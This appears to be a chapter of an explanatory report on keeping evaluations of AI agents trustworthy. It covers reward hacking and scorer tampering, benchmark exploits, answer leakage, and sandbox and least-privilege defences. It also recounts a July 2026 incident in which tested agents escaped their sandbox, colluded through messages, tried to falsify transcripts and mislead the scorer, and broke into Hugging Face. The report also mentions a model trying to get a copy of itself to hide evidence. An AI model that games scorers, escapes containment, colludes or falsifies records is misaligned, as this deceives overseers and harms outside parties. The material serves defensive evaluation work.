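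Conclusions about everyday use need the same caution. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often on METR's tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports OpenAI's estimate that, on real coding tasks from its own employees, the model would do something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 tasks. OpenAI's count includes actions such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so it measures something different from METR's count of cheating, and neither rate can replace the other.

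BenchJack's results are still a serious problem for published scores. Readers can't tell from a score of 100% on SWE-bench Verified alone whether the agent fixed 500 bugs or added a nine-line exploit. The agent's logs and final files could show which it did, and testers can use the list of known exploits to decide what to look for in them.

Repairing the benchmarks worked only in some cases. A coding agent patched each one, and the original exploit usually stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to design flaws that patching the code can't fix, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

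Up to three rounds of patching brought the four more robust benchmarks below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld reached zero. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and a more capable auditor might still find one. The researchers also turned their list of flaws into 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers, including whether anyone has tried to cheat on the test before its release.

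### What a report should contain

A report on an agent's test should give correctness and integrity as separate results. The table illustrates this with 200 invented runs. Its columns show the results of rescoring the work from every run with a clean scorer that the agent couldn't reach.

| What the agent did | Clean scorer passes the work | Clean scorer fails the work |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules | 110 runs | 50 runs |
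| Used leaked answers | 20 runs | 0 runs |
| Tampered with the scorer | 6 runs | 14 runs |

If all 20 runs with tampering reported a pass, the original scorer recorded 150 passes, or 75%. The clean scorer passed 136 runs, or 68%, so the integrity error is 7 points. The clean scorer can't remove the effect of leakage. Counting only passes without a violation leaves 110 runs, or 55%, and excluding runs with violations from the total raises that rate to 69%. With these six counts, readers can apply whichever rule suits their purpose, which they couldn't do with the 75% alone.

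The report should also state which files the agent could read and change, whether it had a network connection, and how much time and how many attempts it had. It should include the wording of the instructions. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, and Zhong and colleagues saw this effect in *ImpossibleBench*.

The testers' access also matters. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, which may help reviewers recognise cheating. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

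Testers should write down what counts as a violation, and how they will score one, before they see any results. Otherwise they could choose the rule that gives the number they prefer. They can still publish results under other rules, as METR did. When those results are as far apart as 11 and 270 hours, the gap is more informative than any single estimate.

Finally, the report should give the detector's recall and false-positive rate, explain how the testers measured them, and state how many alarms a person checked. Readers need this information even if the detector found nothing. If a perfect detector finds no violations in 300 independent runs, the true violation rate could still be about 1%. If the detector finds only half of all violations, the true rate could be about 2%.

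These error rates may not hold for an agent that tries to hide what it is doing. OpenAI reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such behaviour, but would worry more about a future model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A report of a low violation rate should therefore state whether the testers tried their detector on agents that deliberately evade it.

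## Keeping the measurement out of the agent's reach

Someone can test an image classifier on an ordinary laptop, with the labels and scoring code in the same folder, and still get a correct score. The classifier only turns 3,072 numbers into ten, so it doesn't need to be contained.

An agent runs commands, so its testers have to run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can read and change and which other computers it can reach. Sandboxes are usually meant to protect people outside from the agent's actions, but they also protect the score if the scorer, the answers and the records are kept outside, as they should be. If an agent escapes the sandbox, the testers can no longer assume that any of these are intact.

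NIST, the US standards institute, asks that an evaluation's tasks and scoring functions capture what the evaluator intends and resist gaming or subversion by the model. It considers this resistance especially important in tests of agents. A better scorer helps capture the intent, but protecting the scorer from the agent is a security problem.

### Integrity and least privilege

In computer security, integrity means that nobody changes data or programs without authorisation. Clark and Wilson argued in 1987 that businesses need integrity more than secrecy, because they worry mainly about fraud and error. They proposed that people change important data only through approved procedures, and that no one person control every part of a transaction. For example, the clerk who orders goods shouldn't also confirm the delivery and approve the payment. An agent that improves a network, edits the evaluation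 script and writes the results file is like a clerk who does all three.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access that the job requires. In the CIFAR-10 task, the agent needs to read the training images and change train.py, but it doesn't need to change the evaluation script or read the test labels.

Two of their other principles matter for agents. A system should check every attempt to access a file, with no way around the check. Users should share as few mechanisms as possible, because anything many of them depend on can become a path between them.

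### A protected evaluation, step by step

A protected version of the CIFAR-10 test could run like this:

1. The harness creates a fresh workspace from a stored template. Nothing from earlier runs remains in it, so one agent can't leave a cheat for the next.
2. The agent receives the training images with their labels and the test images without theirs. The test labels stay on another machine.
3. The agent works. The harness carries out its commands and writes each one to a log that the agent can't reach.
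4. When the agent has finished, the harness stops all of its programs and copies out only the agreed output, a list of 10,000 predicted labels.
5. On a separate machine, a clean copy of the scorer compares the predictions with the true labels.
6. That machine stores the score, and the testers report it from there. They treat any accuracy figure in the agent's own files as a claim.

If the harness copies the output while the agent's programs are still running, one of them could change the file during the copy. Even a clean scorer can end up running an altered clock or a false comparison if it loads the agent's code. A list of labels avoids this problem, even if the labels are wrong, because a properly written scorer reads the list without running it as code. If the task requires the agent to submit the network itself, the testers can run it in a separate process that returns only its predictions.

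These steps turn the last part of the agent's test into a classifier's test, in which the system supplies only predictions. If the boundary holds, R equals M, and Hoeffding's inequality again limits the effect of luck, provided nobody used the test items to build or choose the network. Any remaining uncertainty about R − M therefore comes from not knowing whether the boundary held, and testers learn more about that by attacking it than by adding test images.

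### Locking the scorer and blocking the data

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen tested two of these protections separately and together. The benchmark's three tasks are to improve a model that predicts credit risk from tabular data, a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the DistilBERT sentence classifier. The harness applies the agent's changes to the workspace, then trains and evaluates the model.

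Each task ran under four access regimes. In the first, the open regime, the agent's edits to the evaluation script could change the reported score, and the training code could read the test data. The second locked the scorer by having the harness take the score from clean code outside the workspace. The third blocked the test data, so the training code got an error if it tried to open the test files. The fourth did both.

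Atinafu and Cohen compared three kinds of behaviour in each regime. A scripted attacker edited the evaluation and read the test data. A harmless control changed nothing. Two "natural" agents were asked to improve the metric, with no suggestion that they tamper or look at the test data. For each of two language models, every regime had 120 attacker runs, 120 control runs and 240 natural-agent runs, for 3,840 runs in all.

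| Access regime | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Natural agents' tampering succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both protections are needed. If the agent can train a network to memorise the test images, the network will score well even on a locked scorer that works correctly. Blocking access to the test data prevents this, but the agent could still edit the script that prints the result.

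The zeros for tampering were expected, because when the scorer was locked, the harness replaced the reported score with the clean one, so the two could not differ. The experiment confirms that the protections worked as designed against these particular attacks. The attacker was also a fixed script, so its 120 successes in 120 runs are closer to one repeated demonstration than to 120 separate pieces of evidence.

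With the scorer locked in this way, the agent can still edit the script in its workspace. The harness doesn't use the edited script for scoring, but it records the change, so testers can see how often an agent tries to tamper while the score stays correct.

In the regimes without a locked scorer, Atinafu and Cohen's comparison value was less secure because the reference code was in the workspace, where the agent could edit it too. An agent that made the same false change to the evaluation script and the reference code would have removed the mismatch, but the harness would still have detected the change to the script.

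None of the 960 harmless control runs, which tested for false alarms, counted as tampering or leakage. But in 11 of the 240 control runs in the open regime, the reported score differed from the reference although the agent had changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen called these runs inconclusive. If they had treated every mismatch as tampering, 4.6% of the honest runs in that regime would have been false alarms. It's unclear what caused the mismatches, since there were none when the test data were blocked, even though the evaluation script was still just as open to change.

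### What the 50% means

The natural agents' 50% rate, which has attracted attention because nobody asked them to cheat, combines two agents that Atinafu and Cohen call "naive" and "instruction". Atinafu and Cohen don't give separate rates, so one agent could have edited the evaluation in every run and the other in none.

The 50% rate weakly suggests that one agent always tampered and the other never did, which would produce exactly half every time. If both agents instead tampered at random in half of their runs, exactly 120 of 240 runs would involve tampering only about 5% of the time, and this would happen with both language models only about 0.3% of the time. However, Atinafu and Cohen give the rate as 0.5 and elsewhere as roughly 50%, so they may have rounded it, in which case either explanation fits. The distinction matters because if one agent always tampered and the other never did,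 the 50% would mostly reflect how many agents of each design they ran. Adding a third agent that never tampered would have lowered it to 33%.

The language models were also very small. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and this version of Qwen has 7 billion. Any change to the evaluation script or to how it reported the score counted as an attempt, so some attempts may have been clumsy edits by models that didn't understand the file. The reported scores were often well above the reference. Tampering would produce such scores, but so could a mistake that training never corrected. The result is therefore poor evidence of how often a leading 2026 model would tamper.

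The natural agents never tried to read the test data during training. In Thaman's benchmark, which used much stronger models, leakage was more common than tampering. The natural agents' models may have been too weak to generate the idea. The log could also have missed some cases, because it recorded file access in the main process but not always in programs that process started. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule about checking every access applies here, and Atinafu and Cohen recommend tracing access at the operating-system level instead.

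Protection also made runs slower. For the natural agents, locking the scorer increased the median running time by about 25% to 31%, while blocking the data added only a few percent. For the harmless control, both protections together added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the natural agents' more frequent evaluations, each of which triggered further trusted checks. A test that calls the clean scorer only once, at the end, would probably add less time. In Thaman's benchmark, hardening the environment hardly affected how many tasks agents completed, so the main drawback may be the extra computing time.

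### Blocking the network

In software tasks, agents may also find the answers online, because the programmers' own fixes are often posted there. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when testers cut off internet access.

The study tested three open models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual and 113 from DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, with three runs per task, after removing later versions of each project from the workspace. Three language models then read the record of every run and voted on whether the agent had looked for an existing solution and whether it had found one that helped, so the study measures leakage rather than tampering.

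| Benchmark and model | Runs with an attempt (%), network open → blocked | Runs with a success (%), open → blocked | Tasks solved (%), open → blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7 → 58.7 | 43.8 → 25.2 | 80.6 → 71.2 |
| Multilingual, GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7 → 83.3 | 71.2 → 23.9 | 87.7 → 75.1 |
| Multilingual, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1 → 91.0 | 79.2 → 34.0 | 89.6 → 76.9 |
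| DeepSWE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.1 → 86.7 | 17.4 → 24.0 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| DeepSWE, GLM-5.3-Flash | 55.5 → 56.6 | 6.2 → 0.0 | 65.5 → 64.0 |
| DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 74.6 → 73.5 | 7.4 → 0.0 | 62.2 → 57.8 |

The agents tried about as often as before, but they succeeded less often in five of the six comparisons. They also searched local sources more. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Qwen searched the project's local history in 19.8% of runs with the network open and 38.7% with it blocked. The share of runs in which it searched other files, package stores and similar sources rose from 33.9% to 54.8%. The history searches never succeeded, because the later versions had been removed. If Ludwig and colleagues had blocked the network but left those versions in place, many of the agents would probably have found the repairs there.

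Nearly all the successes that remained came from memory. With the network blocked, Qwen reconstructed the known repair from its training data in 33.9% of its runs, according to the judges. No sandbox can prevent this, because the answer is in the agent's weights. A static classifier that has memorised the test images has the same advantage, and in both cases the testers need new test items.

Attempts based on memory are hard to recognise. Two of the researchers checked 100 of Qwen's runs with the network blocked and disagreed with the judges about success in 30. The judges counted 18 successes that the researchers didn't, and missed 12 that the researchers found. DeepSeek's apparent increase on DeepSWE, from 17.4% to 24.0%, consists entirely of memory cases in the blocked condition, so it isn't strong evidence that blocking the network made matters worse.

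Telling the agents to write their own solution reduced attempts more. The instruction banned looking up existing fixes or recalling them from memory, and warned that a violation would disqualify the solution. Attempts fell to between 9% and 14% on SWE-bench Multilingual and to 10% or less on DeepSWE. The default prompt had neither allowed nor forbidden such searches, so many of the original attempts may not have been deliberate rule-breaking.

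With the instruction and an open network, the models solved 73.4%, 75.3% and 76.9% of the Multilingual tasks, within about two points of their scores with the network blocked and no instruction. The instruction and the network block thus lowered the inflated scores by similar amounts. But the judges seem to have missed many violations under the instruction. People checked 100 runs with the instruction and an open network and counted 33 attempts and 33 successes, while the judges counted 21 attempts and 10 successes. The sample favoured tasks on which results differed between conditions, so these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that an instruction can't replace strict isolation.

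### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent shows it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag.

OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But the agents all installed software through the same internal service, which had a connection to the outside. They used it first to leave one another messages and then to reach the internet. Saltzer and Schroeder advised system designers to keep this kind of shared mechanism to a minimum.

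Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

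Much of the agents' joint work targeted the scorer. They had quickly found a general way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they got them. They therefore looked for ways to mislead the scorer, change it, or alter their own records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test didn't include this check. The flags alone would have passed, so even an untouched scorer would have given a false result, which is a validity error. The agents spent days trying to tamper with the measurement, which would have been an integrity error, when they didn't need to.

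The two accounts differ in emphasis on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes looking for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, though it adds that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents working after they had the right flag. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could tamper with it, not to steal answers. Keeping the answers off the internet would have removed the motive to search for them, but not the motive to study the scorer.

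The accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether agents altered the records. Wijk and colleagues report that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. In its technical report, OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the graders and monitors read a different copy from the one Wijk and colleagues evaluated, or if the two reports describe different runs. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs and did not check its claims. Their 7% figure is also rough because they relied for much of the reading on AI agents, which they call often unreliable. Outsiders can't tell how complete the logs were without a separate copy of the records from the same runs.

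A boundary that stops 99.9% of agents one at a time may still fail to stop a group of agents that can communicate. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. If they work separately, one escapes on average, and the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If that agent can tell the others how it escaped, all 1,000 may follow.

Very hard or impossible tasks made the problem worse. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent.

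OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. At the end of June, a security alert led staff to the activity, but they decided the test could continue. In early July, they repaired the known weakness, rebuilt the shared service and restarted the evaluations. The agents soon found another way out. OpenAI detected the later activity in its own systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack there had ended.

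### What OpenAI requires now

OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls for each security goal, in case any one of them fails. High-risk code written by a model must now run in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer with restricted access to the real one beneath it. Separate controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding system limit the code's network access. OpenAI is also replacing or restricting the shared services that agents can reach, and adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network limits.

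OpenAI now also requires automatic monitors to read the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For GPT-6 Astra-class models, the monitors also cover all other tool use. The most serious alerts page a staff member at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

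Under this rule, a doubtful alarm stops the test, which did not happen in June. The rule will also stop some runs with no violation, since most of a detector's alarms can be false when violations are rare. That is reasonable if a missed violation could harm another company. The rule would be a poor way to decide whether to count a run as cheating, because a person then has time to read the record.

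OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors weren't running on these evaluations at the time. OpenAI has also since improved them using what it learned from the incident, so the result doesn't show how well they would detect something new.

Parts of the plan are unfinished, including tools to end a run automatically when nobody responds to an alert, which OpenAI is still developing. In August, OpenAI said that it required its strictest safeguards for work with Astra or cyber models, and that a significant number of workloads remained paused until they met this requirement.

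OpenAI also plans to make more use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. This could catch the use of leaked answers, which a simple check for the right flag would accept. But the agents in July tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected such a grader. The more a score depends on the transcript, the more an agent gains by altering it, so these graders need a record that the agent can't write to.

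### Test results in a safety case

A company that wants to release an agent may have to justify relying on such tests. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did.

Suppose a company argues that its agent can't carry out serious cyberattacks because it failed 95% of the tasks in a test. The company needs evidence that the test is valid, meaning that its tasks resemble real attacks, and that the agent didn't change the result, perhaps to make itself look weaker. A short description of the set-up is enough to rule out tampering by a classifier, but for an agent the company would have to list what the agent could reach, report how outside experts had tried to break the boundary,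 and compare records from separate systems.

In a test of cyber skills, evidence that the boundary holds is hardest to get when it matters most, because the test measures the same skills an agent would use to get through the boundary. A low score is fairly safe to believe if the agent is known to be weak, since it probably couldn't have altered the score, but less convincing if the agent might be strong enough to have produced it on purpose. Showing that an agent is weak therefore takes more than a low score. It also requires separate evidence that the boundary would hold against an agent much stronger than the score suggests.

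### When the agent needs access to the tests

Least privilege doesn't help much if the job requires dangerous access. Developers often ask agents to write tests or repair old ones, and an agent can't do either if the test files are read-only.

When an agent's task is to write tests, the testers can score those tests by running them on programs the agent can't reach. For a sorting task, they could keep one correct sorting program and 20 versions with different faults outside the workspace, then run the agent's tests on all 21. Good tests accept the correct program and reject the others. Tests that always pass would reject none of the faulty versions, and tests that always fail would also reject the correct program. The agent can edit its tests freely because they are now the work being scored, and the hidden programs are part of the scorer. Software engineers call this mutation testing. It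 shows only whether the tests catch the planted faults, so a validity error can remain.

Under separation of duty, if the agent has to write both the program and its tests, someone else should write a second set of tests from the task description. Another agent could do this, but if it runs on the same language model, it may misread the description in the same way.

Too strict a boundary can also cause trouble. In May, two months before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but OpenAI had blocked its access. It spent a long time looking for a way around the block and tried to break into the shared software service. Testers who remove access should therefore check that an honest agent can still finish the task, or let it report that it can't. OpenAI is now extending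 its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

A protected test also differs from everyday use. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and harness of its public ChatGPT product. Its July tests left these out to measure the models' full abilities. The result is encouraging for ordinary users, but a rate measured in one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another.

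OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained for very long tasks. In use, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access.

Once an agent is doing real work, there may be no outside scorer. Someone who asks it to repair a program usually has no list of correct answers, only the agent's tests and its report. A person can check some of the work at random. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and falsifies the result in 20 of them. Checking 50 tasks gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one false result, and checking 150 raises this to about 96%. But even 150 checks would find only three of the 20 on average, so the user would learn that the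 agent sometimes falsifies results while the other 17 stayed in use. The checks also work only if the agent can't predict which tasks the person will check, and if the person examines the work itself and not just the agent's account of it.
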